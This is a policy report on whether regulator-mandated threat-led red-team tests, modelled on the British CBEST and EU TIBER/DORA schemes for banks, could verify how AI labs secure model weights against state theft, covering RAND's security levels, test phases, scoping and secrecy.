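# Regulator-ordered attack tests, and whether they could check how AI labs protect model weights

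## Model weights and tests that imitate real attackers

A threat-led test is an authorised attack on a working organisation, kept secret from the staff who defend it. Hired testers work out who would plausibly want to attack the organisation and how, then try those methods themselves. British financial regulators have put banks through such tests for more than a decade, and EU law now requires them of selected financial firms. Frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, have a superficially similar security problem. Their models are stored as files on servers, some foreign governments have good reason to want those files, and outsiders have few ways to judge whether a lab could keep those governments out. Regulators might be able to check this with the method they already use on banks. Whether that check would be credible depends on what a thief would want to steal,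 how capable a thief the lab must plan for, and what the tests involve.

### What a thief would be after

A language model is stored as a very long list of numbers, called model weights. Training uses a great deal of computation to adjust these numbers until the model answers well. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the American research institute RAND that gave this field much of its vocabulary, estimates that a frontier model's weights take up terabytes of storage. The weights are the product of nearly everything a lab has spent on chips, data and research. RAND quotes training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and almost $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a finished model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or roughly 750 words. Those prices have changed a lot since, but weights attract thieves because running a model costs so much less than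 training one.

To use a model's weights, someone who has them needs only the model's architecture, which is the layout the weights fit into, and computers to run it on. RAND thinks a thief might be able to work out the architecture from the weights.

A lab cannot recall a stolen copy of a model. When a lab offers a model over the internet, it can monitor requests, refuse some of them, close accounts or withdraw the model, because the requests pass through its own computers. It loses these controls when a thief runs a copy elsewhere. Copying also leaves the original in place, so the lab may not notice the theft for some time. RAND counts at least one such theft of a leading model, and possibly a second, citing press reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024.

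The most obvious reason for a state to steal model weights is speed. As Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, an adversary with the weight file can immediately run the model and retrain it for its own purposes, without doing any of the research. States also have more reason to steal weights as models improve. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for defence against the most capable states, is mainly concerned with a lab that is close to automating AI research. At that stage, a model is more valuable for speeding up the lab's own work than for serving customers, and a rival state would want either to have it or to stop others from having it. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and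 civil society what AI security needs most. The respondents ranked a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI assets first in importance.

A stolen model, however, will become outdated, because the lab it came from will train a better one. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues argue that know-how, such as a more efficient training method, can in some respects be worth more than any single model, because a thief can apply it to one generation after another. But weights are easier to guard, because they are a definite file that a lab can confine to a limited number of places, while know-how is spread across code, documents, conversations and people's heads. Weights also suit a test, since everyone can agree afterwards on whether the testers reached the file.

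Theft of weights differs from distillation, in which a developer puts a large number of questions to a strong model and trains another model on the answers. The new model picks up some of the original's skill without a break-in, and the original's weights never leave the lab. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns...* (2026), a US advisory issued in September, accuses six companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The agencies accept distillation as a legitimate and useful research technique, but they object to the scale of these campaigns and to access that broke the American companies' terms of use.

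The remedies differ too. Against distillation, the NSA, CISA and FBI recommend watching for abnormal accounts and usage, subtly altering the answers that suspected distillers receive, and sharing intelligence between companies. These measures do little to control who can reach the servers that hold the weights. A lab could be good at one kind of defense and bad at the other, so a test that sends a red team after the weight files would reveal very little about its defenses against distillation. The distinction is partly a matter of definition, however, because RAND includes mimicry of the weights in its subject and so lists distillation among its 38 ways of attack.

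### RAND's five security levels

No lab can defend against everyone, so a lab that claims its weights are "secure" needs to specify which attackers they are secure against. RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and the labs, and sorted attacking operations into five classes by their people, time, money and existing access. It then defined a security level for each class.

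| Level | Attacker the lab should withstand | Upper end of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and untargeted mass attacks | One person with limited expertise, several days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | One capable person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates; insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, $1 million; or an insider with fewer means but significant access |
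| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies and similar bodies | 100 specialists, a year, $10 million, plus state resources such as legal cover |
| SL5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable states | 1,000 specialists with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years, $1 billion, plus access built up over decades |

State attackers occupy two rows of the table, SL4 and SL5, and those in the SL5 row have ten times the people and a hundred times the money. RAND estimates that the top cyber nations can mount more than 100 SL4-class operations a year but reserve SL5-class operations for a handful of targets. How well a lab must defend itself against a state therefore depends on how badly the state wants that particular model.

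RAND is also less confident about the top of the scale. It says a system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" the attacker it is meant to stop, but that an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" top-priority state operations. In 2024, RAND considered SL5 not yet achievable and expected that labs would need help from the national security community to reach it. Its experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Their views ranged from believing that the SL3 measures would be enough against all attackers to believing that no system could ever seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. The upper half of the scale is best read as informed judgement rather than measurement.

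For each level, RAND also drew up a benchmark, a list of the measures it thinks a system at that level needs at a minimum. The lists are cumulative. SL3 calls for two independent layers of security, SL4 for four and SL5 for eight. RAND presents the benchmarks as neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime, and it concedes that experts find it hard, and sometimes controversial, to judge whether a real system meets them. Each level is defined by the attackers a system can stop, but its benchmark only lists measures, so a lab could adopt every measure and still lose its weights. An attack test might show whether the measures stop the attacker in practice.

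Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, writing for RAND in July 2026, reprint RAND's five levels from 2024 unchanged except for new labels, WSL1 to WSL5, for weights. They also add a parallel scale, ISL1 to ISL5, for the protection of know-how. The draft by Thiergart and colleagues comes from the SL5 Task Force, a separate non-profit that borrowed the name of RAND's top level and deals only with that level. Recent security reviews placed Anthropic and OpenAI at or just below level three on a five-level scale, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026).

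### Audits, penetration tests and threat-led tests

"Security testing" covers several activities that produce quite different evidence. In an audit, a reviewer compares an organisation's controls with a written standard, mostly by reading policies, sampling records and interviewing staff. In a penetration test, specialists with permission try to break into something to find its weaknesses.

The EU's rules for financial firms distinguish threat-led tests from penetration tests. According to recital 12 (one of the explanatory paragraphs before the binding articles) of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025), conventional penetration tests give a detailed and useful picture of technical and configuration flaws, often in a single system or environment in isolation, but they do not show the full course of a targeted attack on an entire organisation, including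 its people, processes and technology. A threat-led test covers all of these, begins with research into who would attack that particular organisation, and takes place in secret on the systems the organisation uses every day.

Suppose a lab has a rule that two people must approve any transfer of weights out of secure storage. An auditor would read the rule and check a sample of transfers to confirm that two people had approved each one. A penetration tester would look for flaws in the approval software. The red team in a threat-led test would try to get the file by any route its scenario allowed, and might never touch the approval software because it had found a less well guarded copy elsewhere. It would also learn whether anybody noticed the attack, which the auditor and the penetration tester could not easily find out.

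These realistic tests cover less than an audit does. An auditor can check every control on a list, while a red team follows a small number of scenarios for a few months. RAND groups its 38 kinds of attack into nine categories and warns that strength in one does not make up for weakness in another, so a red team that tries one route and fails leaves the rest untested. Reaching the weights is strong evidence that the lab is vulnerable, but failing to reach them is much weaker evidence that it is safe. How much weaker depends on how hard the testers tried and how closely they resembled the attacker in question.

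Britain has run these tests since 2014 under a scheme called CBEST. The European central banks published a common framework, TIBER-EU, in 2018. On 14 December 2022, the EU adopted the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which made the tests compulsory for selected financial firms. In 2025, the Commission issued the detailed rules quoted above, which follow TIBER-EU's method, and the central banks updated TIBER-EU to match DORA.

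### Who takes part

A threat-led test has five parties. The test authority is the public body that orders the test and oversees it from start to finish. Its powers to order tests vary by jurisdiction. Under the EU rules, the authority appoints test managers to each test, and the European Commission concluded from experience with TIBER-EU that there should be at least two. The Commission also strongly encourages authorities to keep those managers off ordinary supervision of the firm during the test, partly so that the firm treats the test as a chance to learn.

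A control team inside the firm, which CBEST calls the control group, knows about the test and manages it. Its members are a few senior people with the authority to make decisions, and under CBEST they can halt the test at any time if they fear damage to a system or disruption to an important service. The blue team, the firm's ordinary defenders, is not told about the test, because defenders who expected an attack would be more alert than usual and the result would not reflect the firm's normal defences.

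The remaining two parties usually come from outside the firm. A threat intelligence provider studies which attackers might realistically target the firm and what they could find out about it, then writes the attack scenarios. The red team plays the attacker. The EU rules allow a firm to use its own staff as testers under certain conditions, but the threat intelligence provider must always be external.

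In CBEST, both are independent companies with special accreditation, and the firm under test hires them. So the authority orders and oversees the test but doesn't hire the testers or carry out the test itself. Company audits work in much the same way and raise the same question of how independent a tester can be from its client.

### How a CBEST test runs

The Bank of England's *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments*, the 2024 guide for participating firms, divides a test into four phases.

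Initiation takes about 6 weeks. The regulator launches the test, and the firm assembles its control group and hires its two providers. The regulator and the firm also settle the scope by agreeing on which of the firm's important business services to test, which systems those services depend on, and what the red team should try to achieve there.

The threat intelligence phase lasts about 10 weeks. The provider draws up evidence-based profiles of likely attackers, gathers the information they could find about the services in scope, and uses this to write scenarios. During this phase, the red team also checks that the scenarios are feasible and works with the provider on a draft test plan. The Bank uses the term "golden thread" for the link from the threats a firm faces, and the harm they could do to the wider economy, to the attacks the testers eventually carry out.

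Penetration testing is the longest phase, at about 14 weeks. This includes planning and review, so the red team spends less than 14 weeks attacking. The providers also write two assessments of the firm, covering how well it detects and responds to intruders and how mature its own threat intelligence is. A closure phase of about 4 weeks follows. The firm completes its remediation plan, a written commitment to what it will repair, the providers give the regulator their feedback, and the regulator starts to supervise the repairs.

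These figures add up to 34 weeks, or just under eight months, yet the Bank of England puts the average project at around 9 to 12 months. The Bank says the phases commonly overlap, which should make a test shorter than 34 weeks. The extra months presumably come from the factors it says affect the timetable: how fast the firm can procure its providers, whether those providers are free, and what the remediation plan contains. The Bank warns firms not to treat the indicative weeks as a fixed plan, and tells them to allow more time for testing if the scope requires it.

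The EU divides the time differently. Gathering the intelligence there typically takes about 4 weeks, and the European Commission wants the active attack alone to last at least 12 weeks. Either way, the red team has about three months, which is within the range RAND assumes for a crime syndicate. RAND assumes up to a year for a routine operation by a leading state agency, and several years for a top-priority one.

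## Who can order a test, and under what law

Any company can pay people to attack it. A test is regulator-mandated when a public authority decides it will happen and has some way to act against a firm that refuses. The legal force behind that decision varies. British regulators "request" a CBEST test and rely on their general powers over every bank, while EU law places a direct duty on selected firms. Firms can also start a test themselves and then ask the regulator to accept it.

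### Britain's requests

The Bank of England lists three occasions for a CBEST test. In routine supervision, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) agree on a list of firms and request a test from each. The PRA is the part of the Bank that oversees the soundness of banks and insurers, and the FCA oversees how firms treat customers and behave in markets. A firm can also ask for a test as part of its own security programme, if the regulator agrees. After a cyber incident, the regulator can request a test to help check the firm's repairs.

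A CBEST test begins with a letter from the regulator telling the firm that it is requesting one, according to the Bank of England's *CBEST Implementation Guide*. The firm then has 40 working days to contact its supervisors. The Bank cites no statutory power when it describes the letter.

A bank would still find it hard to say no, because it needs the regulators' authorisation to do business and they have several ways of making demands on it. Section 137A of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 allows the FCA to make any rules for authorised firms that it considers necessary or expedient for its objectives. The FCA can also order an individual firm to put particular controls in place or to stop taking on new clients, according to *FCA and PRA enforcement in 2023* (2024). Section 166, the subject of GRIP's *How to navigate a skilled person review*, allows both regulators to make a firm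 appoint an outside expert to report to them. That power comes closest to CBEST, in which the firm also hires outsiders and the regulator reads their work.

These are general supervisory powers, and using one to force a firm to accept a simulated attack would be a further step. The Bank of England says the PRA's enforcement powers apply where firms contravene legal and regulatory requirements, and declining a request is not obviously a contravention. But the Bank also says that financial institutions "are required to test and exercise" to understand cyber threats. A firm that declined CBEST would presumably have to satisfy its supervisors in some other way.

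A bank feels pressure to accept a test mostly because it deals with the same regulators year after year on matters it cares about more, and it has little to gain by refusing. This part of the British model would be difficult to copy for AI labs. A lab could ignore the same letter from an authority that had no other hold over it, so the authority would need either a licensing power or a law explicitly requiring labs to accept tests.

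### Tests that the firm leads

CBEST is meant for firms whose failure would threaten the financial system. For other firms, the PRA and FCA offer a lighter scheme called STAR-FS (Simulated Targeted Attack and Response for the Finance Sector), described in the Bank of England's *STAR-FS UK Implementation Guide* (2024). STAR-FS has much the same phases as CBEST, and its testers also attack live systems, but the firm manages the test itself.

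A firm can start a STAR-FS test on its own initiative. The regulators may recognise it as a supervisory assessment if the firm notifies them, lets them comment on the scope, and sends them the remediation plan at the end.

The regulators see less of a STAR-FS test than of a CBEST test. In STAR-FS, they receive a summary, and a firm that disagrees with its testers' findings can add caveats to the reports before the regulators get them. In CBEST, the regulators supply contract clauses that entitle them to copies of every draft and final document the providers write, along with supporting information, and the firm must not redact the reports unnecessarily. The regulators can then compare the drafts with the final version to see whether a finding has become milder.

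The two schemes also differ in where testers report a client they suspect of rigging the result, for instance by leaving a vulnerable system out of scope or warning the defenders. CBEST testers must report it to the regulator, according to the Bank of England, while STAR-FS testers report it to CREST, the industry body that accredits them. STAR-FS presumably takes up less of the regulators' time and so can reach more firms, but the regulators have to take more on trust.

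### From invitation to duty in the EU

The EU's scheme, TIBER-EU, was voluntary at first. The European Central Bank's *TIBER-EU Framework* (January 2025) still lets authorities choose whether to adopt it. An authority that does so publishes a national version, such as TIBER-DE in Germany or TIBER-NL in the Netherlands, and decides which firms to invite, taking into account which have volunteered. The authority may also require firms to take part where the law allows.

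TIBER-EU's method isn't limited to finance. The ECB calls the framework "sector-agnostic" and mentions telecommunications and utility companies as possible additions. A government could therefore invite an AI lab to take this kind of test without writing a new framework, though the lab would be free to decline.

DORA, which has applied since 17 January 2025, made threat-led tests mandatory for some financial firms. Article 26, the European Union's *Advanced testing of ICT tools, systems and processes based on TLPT* (2022), requires the firms that an authority identifies to carry out a test "at least every 3 years" (ICT means information and communication technology). Microenterprises and firms under DORA's simplified regime are exempt. A firm's supervisor can ask it to test more or less often, depending on its risk profile and circumstances. Article 27 sets requirements for the testers.

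Testing every three years was already the norm under TIBER-EU. The ECB cites the cost of a test and the resources it takes up as the reasons for this interval, and does not estimate how quickly a firm's defences change.

TIBER-EU remains in use alongside DORA as a manual. The ECB's *TIBER-EU SSM Implementation Guide* (2025) describes DORA and the Commission's detailed rules as the "what" of testing and TIBER-EU as the "how", and notes that only DORA and the Commission's rules bind firms. To bring the manual into line, the central banks added the legal deadlines and made it compulsory for attackers and defenders to work through the results together, according to the ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework updated to align with DORA* (2025). They also stopped requiring each adopting authority to write a full national guide.

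Voluntary tests are still possible, but they don't reduce the obligation. If a large bank supervised by the ECB volunteers for a TIBER test now, the ECB will not treat it as a DORA test or take it into account when scheduling the compulsory one.

### Which firms must take a test

The European Commission limits threat-led tests to firms for which they are justified, because the tests are complex and carry risks. It does so in Article 2 of its 2025 regulation, which lists categories of firm that must take a test unless the authority decides otherwise.

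Some categories have no numerical threshold, including banks that regulators have designated as systemically important, globally or within a country, and all central counterparties, which stand between buyers and sellers in financial trades. For other categories, the Commission sets size thresholds. A payment institution qualifies if it handled more than €150 billion of payments in each of the two preceding calendar years. An electronic trading venue qualifies if it has more than 5% of EU turnover in, for example, shares or bonds over the same period, or the largest share of its national market.

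A test authority can exempt a listed firm if an assessment shows that the firm's impact, importance for financial stability or technology risk doesn't justify a test. It can also require a test from a kind of firm that isn't listed, and the Commission mentions crypto-asset companies as newcomers whose importance may grow. The assessment includes the firm's size, its connections to other firms, how easily others could replace its services, the threats it faces, and how well it can detect and respond to an intrusion.

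A firm might be exempted from testing because its security is poor. The Commission lets authorities consider a firm's technological "maturity" when granting exemptions, but doesn't specify whether a less mature firm should be more or less likely to get one. The ECB, however, designed TIBER-EU for firms that are "sufficiently mature from an ICT perspective", presumably because a firm that is easy to break into would learn little from the test that an ordinary audit would not reveal. An authority that exempted a weak firm would still need another way to check its defences.

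The thresholds mostly measure the damage a firm's failure would do to everyone else. Attackers' interest in what the firm has counts only as part of the assessment. For AI labs, that interest would probably need to count for more, since a lab with few customers could hold weights that a state would go to great lengths to steal.

### The ECB and the largest banks

A member state can designate one public authority to handle threat-led tests for its financial sector, or delegate some of the tasks to another. However, the ECB is the test authority for the largest banks in the euro area's supervisory system, the "significant institutions", which it supervises directly. MFSA's *TIBER-MT and DORA TLPT-MT National Implementation Document* (2025), the Maltese financial regulator's version of the scheme, therefore leaves them out.

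The ECB published its guide for these banks on 21 November 2025, as Regulation Tomorrow reported. The ECB uses the Commission's criteria to draw up a list of banks, which it updates every year, and can add its own criteria that lengthen or shorten the list. A bank first learns that it is on the list and names a single contact person, so that few people know a test is coming. The test starts later, with a separate notification letter.

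The ECB can assign the oversight of a test to a team at a national supervisor or central bank, but the ECB remains ultimately responsible. This lets it use people who have run tests under the national TIBER schemes.

If a bank runs its test badly, the test manager first warns the head of the control team. If nothing improves, the matter goes to the ECB's central testing team, which can end the test and require the bank to repeat it. The ECB can also withhold the attestation, which confirms that a test met the legal requirements. The bank may continue the test to learn from it, but the test no longer counts under DORA.

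The guide adds no legal duties. PwC Legal's *ECB-SSM redraws the boundary between prudential rules and supervisory expectations* (2026) reports that the ECB has since confirmed this about its supervisory publications in general, and that a bank's departure from one of its guides should not by itself provoke a supervisory reaction. A bank could therefore organise some details differently, as long as it still met DORA and the Commission's rules.

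### What the firm does and what the authority does

Even when a test is compulsory, the firm pays for it and does most of the work, while the authority mainly approves or rejects what the firm proposes. The European Commission requires the authority to take part in every phase, but wants it to limit its approvals to the documents and decisions that directly affect the test, to avoid overloading its staff.

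| Step | The firm | The test authority |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Submits a project plan, a contact and a code name within 3 months of notification | Sends the notification and validates the plan |
| Control team | Chooses the members | Validates the choice and any later changes |
| Scope | Submits a document, approved by its board, within 6 months of notification | Approves the document |
| Providers | Selects, hires and pays the threat intelligence provider and outside testers | Can stop the firm from signing with providers that fall short of the legal requirements |
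| Plans | Submits the threat intelligence report and approves the attack plan | Approves both |
| Attack | Manages the test and can suspend it in an emergency | Gets at least weekly reports; must agree to changes of plan and to the end of the attack |
| Closure | Submits a summary of findings and a remediation plan | Checks the testers' and defenders' reports, approves the summary and issues the attestation |

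This gives the authority many chances to block a weak test but little responsibility for what happens during one. The ECB states that the test manager is not accountable for the control team's actions, the running of the test or its results. If the red team crashes a payment system, the bank is responsible. This makes sense because the bank knows its systems best and can stop an attack fastest. The drawback is that the authority can reject unqualified testers but cannot choose the most aggressive ones.

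British regulators have more say over a test's scope than EU authorities do. In CBEST, the regulator identifies the business services to test, and the firm then proposes the systems behind them. Under the EU rules, the firm selects the functions and the authority approves its selection. The Bank of England also arranges a three-hour workshop where the regulator comments on the threat intelligence, and the provider cannot finalise its reports until it incorporates those comments.

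The Commission advises authorities not to involve test managers in supervising a firm during its test, hoping to protect both confidentiality and learning. The firm's control team has good reason to be guarded with someone who will also judge the firm's risk management. It might steer the test towards systems it trusts, or be slow to admit that a defence has failed. If the test manager has no supervisory role, the team can report the failure and get help continuing the test. The test may also be easier to keep secret if the supervisors who regularly meet the firm's staff are not running it.

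The separation is limited, because authorities short of staff or expertise can disregard the advice, and the bank's supervisors receive the results anyway. At the ECB, the Joint Supervisory Team, which supervises the bank from day to day, comments on the scope before the test and assesses the findings and remediation plan afterwards. A bank that expects this may be guarded from the start. The separation mainly protects the test while it is under way.

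CBEST has no such separation. The regulator's team includes both supervisors and cyber specialists, and the Bank of England expects them to use the results to judge the firm's security. This gives supervisors a fuller picture and makes it easier for them to insist on repairs, but the firm may be less candid. The rules alone don't show which arrangement produces the more honest test.

### Schemes outside Europe

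Other countries have adopted similar methods. *Varying shades of red* (Kleijmeer, Prenio and Yong, 2019), a Bank for International Settlements paper, compared such frameworks and found that authorities had set them up mainly for large and critical financial institutions.

The Council of Financial Regulators, which coordinates Australia's financial authorities, launched the country's scheme, CORIE (Cyber Operational Resilience Intelligence-led Exercises), in December 2020. One of its main aims was to give regulators data on weaknesses that might threaten the whole market, according to the Council's *CORIE framework launched to test cyber resilience of Australia's financial services industry* (2020). The regulators piloted CORIE before extending it. The Council's *Revised CORIE framework and rollout* (2022) announced minor changes and said the regulators would choose later participants according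 to risk. Australia thus selects firms by judgement, as Britain does, whereas the EU starts from published thresholds.

Canada's financial supervisor, OSFI, published its framework in April 2023 as an advisory addressed to banks, insurers and trust companies (OSFI (2023)). Commercial intelligence and red team companies carry out the tests in Canada too, and OSFI intends the assessments to be regular.

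### Tests across borders

A large bank operates in many countries, each with an authority that wants to know whether it is secure. Separate tests would be expensive, and each would add to the risk of disrupting live systems, so the EU has rules for authorities to share a single test.

The bank's home authority normally leads the test. It decides which other authorities to involve, based on where the bank runs its critical functions, and informs them. Those authorities have 20 working days to assign their own test manager or ask to observe. Observers receive the scope, the summary of findings, the remediation plan and the attestation. The lead authority can limit how many authorities participate to keep the test manageable.

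Several firms can also share a test. A joint test covers firms that belong to one group and have common systems, or that use the same technology provider inside a group. The European Commission prefers a joint test to individual ones where it saves money and resources without weakening the result. A pooled test covers firms that depend on the same outside technology provider, and at least one attack scenario must include that provider's systems. The ECB expects to allow pooled tests of its banks only in exceptional cases, when a bank proposes one and the provider is willing to take part. For AI labs that rent computing from the same cloud company, a test limited to a lab's own systems could miss some of the places where its weights are stored.

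Mutual recognition lets authorities in other countries rely on a test without ordering another, once the lead test manager has signed the attestation. The attestation confirms that the firm followed the mandatory steps that apply everywhere. The ECB allows a test manager to invalidate a test, for example if someone has broken its secrecy or there are strong signs of foul play. Other countries using TIBER-EU will then not recognise it.

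British and EU authorities decide case by case whether to cooperate on a test. A firm that wants a cross-border CBEST must first get the British regulators' consent and then approach the foreign authorities, who may decline to take part. If the foreign authorities use another framework, they and the British regulators have to agree on the process, documents and responsibilities before the first meeting with the firm. The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic* (2025) again presents CBEST as suitable for use with foreign regulators and frameworks. However, a shared test counts as a CBEST only if it meets CBEST's minimum criteria, and as a TIBER test only if it meets all of TIBER-EU's mandatory requirements.

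British law does let regulators help a foreign regulator in other ways. Under section 55Q of the Financial Services and Markets Act, reproduced in the UK government's *FSMA FCA powers Keeling Schedule* (2023), either British regulator can use its own-initiative powers to support an overseas regulator. These powers let it change a firm's permissions or impose requirements on the firm without an application from the firm. They apply only to firms that the British regulators already authorise, so they could not be used against a technology company outside financial regulation.

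## What is tested: scope, live systems and secrecy

After an authority orders a test, it and the firm must agree on what the red team will attack. They record this in a scope document, which starts with the services that outsiders depend on, then lists the systems behind them, and ends with flags, the targets that the red team tries to reach. A badly chosen scope can make the test nearly worthless, because a failure to reach an unimportant target shows very little about the firm's defences.

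### From function to flag

The regulator names important business services for a CBEST test. The Bank of England defines these as services to outsiders whose disruption could threaten the UK financial system, the firm's soundness, the protection of policyholders or the orderly running of markets, or could cause clients intolerable harm. The control group proposes the systems that support these services and explains its choice with an impact assessment.

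Finally, the regulator and the control group agree on the harms the testers will attempt. These can be harms to confidentiality (someone sees or copies information they shouldn't have), integrity (someone alters information) or availability (someone stops a system from working). The firm's executive sponsor signs the finished document. The testers must consider every agreed harm when they plan the attack, but they set their priorities according to the threat intelligence.

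Under DORA, the firm starts by listing all its critical functions, meaning those whose disruption would materially impair its finances, the continuity of its services or its compliance with financial law. It then chooses which of them to test. In Article 9(7) of its 2025 regulation, the European Commission tells firms to consider seven criteria:

- how critical the function is, and what it could do to the financial sector and to financial stability
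- how much the firm's daily business depends on it
- how easily something else could replace it
- how closely it connects with other functions
- where it is located
- how far other firms in the sector depend on it
- any available threat intelligence about it

The Commission adds in a recital that a function's symbolic or political status matters as well as its economic importance. It doesn't say how to weigh the criteria. Only the last criterion directly concerns attackers. The others, like the thresholds for choosing firms, mostly measure how much damage a failure would do.

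In the document its board approves, the firm must list the supporting systems for each function it includes, the countries where it uses them, any outside supplier and some preliminary flags. The authority approves the document if it is complete and would lead to an appropriate and effective test. As a rule of thumb, the ECB considers ten functions per firm an adequate maximum, and it wants at least one flag for each system in scope.

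The ECB's *TIBER-EU Scope Specification Document Guidance* (2025) includes a worked example about interbank payments. Part of that function is payment services for major financial institutions, which need a steady flow of payments to keep cash available. The systems that support this service are the SWIFT network infrastructure, which banks use to send each other payment messages, and the gateway through which a bank connects to that network.

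Each system has its own flag. For the infrastructure, the red team must show that it could harm availability by disrupting the internal SWIFT systems, which would delay or stop transactions. For the gateway, it must demonstrate a theft of funds by changing the accounts that receive the money, which would harm integrity. Neither flag involves a breach of confidentiality, which is the harm that stealing model weights would cause.

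These flags describe a result, and the testers choose the method. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Scope Specification Template* (2020), which the newer guidance replaced, took the same approach. Its example for retail internet banking was the ability to start an unauthorised credit transfer.

A scope document sets out what the red team may target. The ECB warns that some functions in scope may go untested, because the final choice of scenarios depends on the threat intelligence. The parties can revise the flags as they learn more, but once the authority has approved the attack plan, it must agree to any change.

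### Who could narrow the scope

The firm has the most to gain from a narrow scope and the most opportunity to narrow it. It could leave out a function it knows to be weak, or include the function but omit the oldest system that supports it. It could also propose flags on the systems it defends best. Some omissions are legitimate, since a fragile system may be too dangerous to attack, but the authority has to distinguish these from omissions meant to hide weaknesses.

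CBEST deals with the first problem by having the regulator choose the services. In the EU, the firm must explain in writing why it left out each critical function, and repeat those reasons in the summary it submits after the test. The Commission also requires the attestation to identify any function in scope that the testers did not test, so that an authority in another country relying on the attestation can see what was missed.

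The red team may still attack a weak system that was left off the list of targets. The ECB lets the team use the firm's entire infrastructure to get in and move towards its targets, as a real attacker would, but the Commission forbids testers to include out-of-scope systems without authorisation. The two rules are compatible if the scope limits the targets and the control team authorises the routes. A control team could, however, use the ban to block an awkward route. CBEST testers who suspected this would have to report it.

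The authority may know a bank's main functions well from years of supervision, but it mostly relies on the bank to tell it which systems support them. A bank that has lost track of an old system will leave it out without meaning to, and neither the board nor the authority is likely to notice, though the red team might come across it by accident.

### Why testers attack live systems

The Bank of England requires CBEST tests to run on live systems, including the firm's ordinary corporate network, unless there are legal or ethical obstacles. Attacking a copy would be safer, but staff would not defend it as seriously as the real system, and it would probably lack the old accounts and hurried exceptions to security rules that build up in a working system.

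The European Commission acknowledges that a live test could cause outages, crash or damage critical systems, or lose, alter or disclose data. Before the attack, the control team must assess these risks, including the possible effects on the financial sector as a whole. It must also consider what the blue team might do, because defenders who believe an attack is real could interrupt a critical service or corrupt data while fighting it. The firm might also fail to restore every affected system afterwards.

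The control team consults the test managers on its assessment and must review it if the authority finds it inadequate. The ECB wants firms to make sure before the test that they can back up and restore the systems in scope. Under the Commission's rules, the providers must have insurance that covers misconduct and negligence. When the test ends, they must securely delete any passwords they obtained, and the testers must remove any software they planted.

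A live test can also reveal a weakness that is too serious to leave open until the final report. If the threat intelligence provider in a CBEST test finds one, it must tell the control group immediately, and the firm may fix it. The Bank of England then lets the red team simulate the weakness, so that the repair doesn't put the testers at a disadvantage.

The power to stop a test lies mainly with the control team, but the terms vary. A CBEST control group can order a temporary halt, and the ECB's general framework also allows a complete halt. The Commission allows suspension only in exceptional circumstances, such as a risk to data or critical functions. The ECB's guide for the largest banks lets the control team pause a test "in agreement with" the test manager, though in an emergency a bank would presumably stop the test before getting that agreement.

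Involving the test manager guards against a firm suspending the test for the wrong reason, such as the red team getting close to a flag. A firm also can't end the attack early on its own, because the testers, the threat intelligence provider and the authority must all agree. The Commission doesn't specify whether time spent suspended counts towards the 12-week minimum.

### Keeping the test secret

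The fewer people who know about a test, the less likely the blue team is to hear of it. In its *TIBER-EU Control Team Guidance* (2025), the ECB therefore asks firms to keep the control team as small as possible, though it sets no fixed size. In CBEST, the control group usually includes just one expert for each system, and the regulator must approve any change in its membership.

The Bank of England wants the group's members to be at the top of the chain for reporting security incidents. If the blue team notices the attack and raises the alarm, its report should reach someone who knows about the test before anyone calls the police.

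Running a test in secret takes the control team a lot of time. The ECB's estimates of weekly hours add up to about 410 to 950 over a whole test for the head of the team, and about 250 to 530 for each other member. They have to fit this around their usual jobs without telling colleagues what they are doing. The ECB advises them to sign non-disclosure agreements, partly for their own protection.

Everyone involved refers to the test by a code name, which in CBEST must be unrelated to the firm's name. The firm removes personal data and technical details, such as system names, from its reports before sending them to the regulator. The threat intelligence provider avoids direct contact with the firm's systems as far as possible. It waits until the attack is over to assess the firm's own intelligence staff, because the Bank of England worries that an earlier assessment would alert people to the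 test.

One purpose of the test is to find out whether the blue team notices the red team and what it does next, so detection doesn't mean the test has failed. The ECB wants the control team to let the blue team's response continue unless it would harm the business or bring in outsiders who shouldn't be involved. Its examples include shutting down critical servers, reporting the incident to the supervisor or going to the police. In such cases, the head of the control team should pause the test and deal with the problem while revealing as little as possible.

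If the test is detected, the control team proposes a way to continue in secret, which the test managers must validate. If there is no other way to continue, the Commission allows the red and blue teams to work together for a limited period, with the authority's prior approval. In one version, which the Commission calls "catch-and-release", the defenders catch the testers and then let them resume. The test can then continue, but the rest of it reveals less about how the defenders would handle a surprise attack.

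A leak is more serious than a detection because it can lead to the firm losing its attestation. If the control team suspects that the defenders know about the test, it must tell the authority immediately. But a deliberate leak is hard to discover. Tipping off the head of security could improve a firm's result more than any change to the scope, and would leave no trace in the documents. The authority would have to rely on the control team to admit it, or on the testers to notice that the defenders were unusually alert.

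### When an outside supplier runs the system

Banks often depend on other companies to run systems that support their critical functions. In the payments example, the ECB lists SWIFT as the supplier for both systems, but the availability flag covers only the "internal" SWIFT infrastructure, which presumably means the bank's own part of the network.

A firm can name its suppliers in the scope document but may not be able to authorise attacks on them. The Bank of England warns that without permission for the systems in scope, testers could breach the Computer Misuse Act, Britain's law against unauthorised access to computers. A bank can't give that permission for someone else's machines unless its contract allows it. The ECB recommends that firms make sure their contracts with technology suppliers permit testing, or add a clause permitting it to future contracts.

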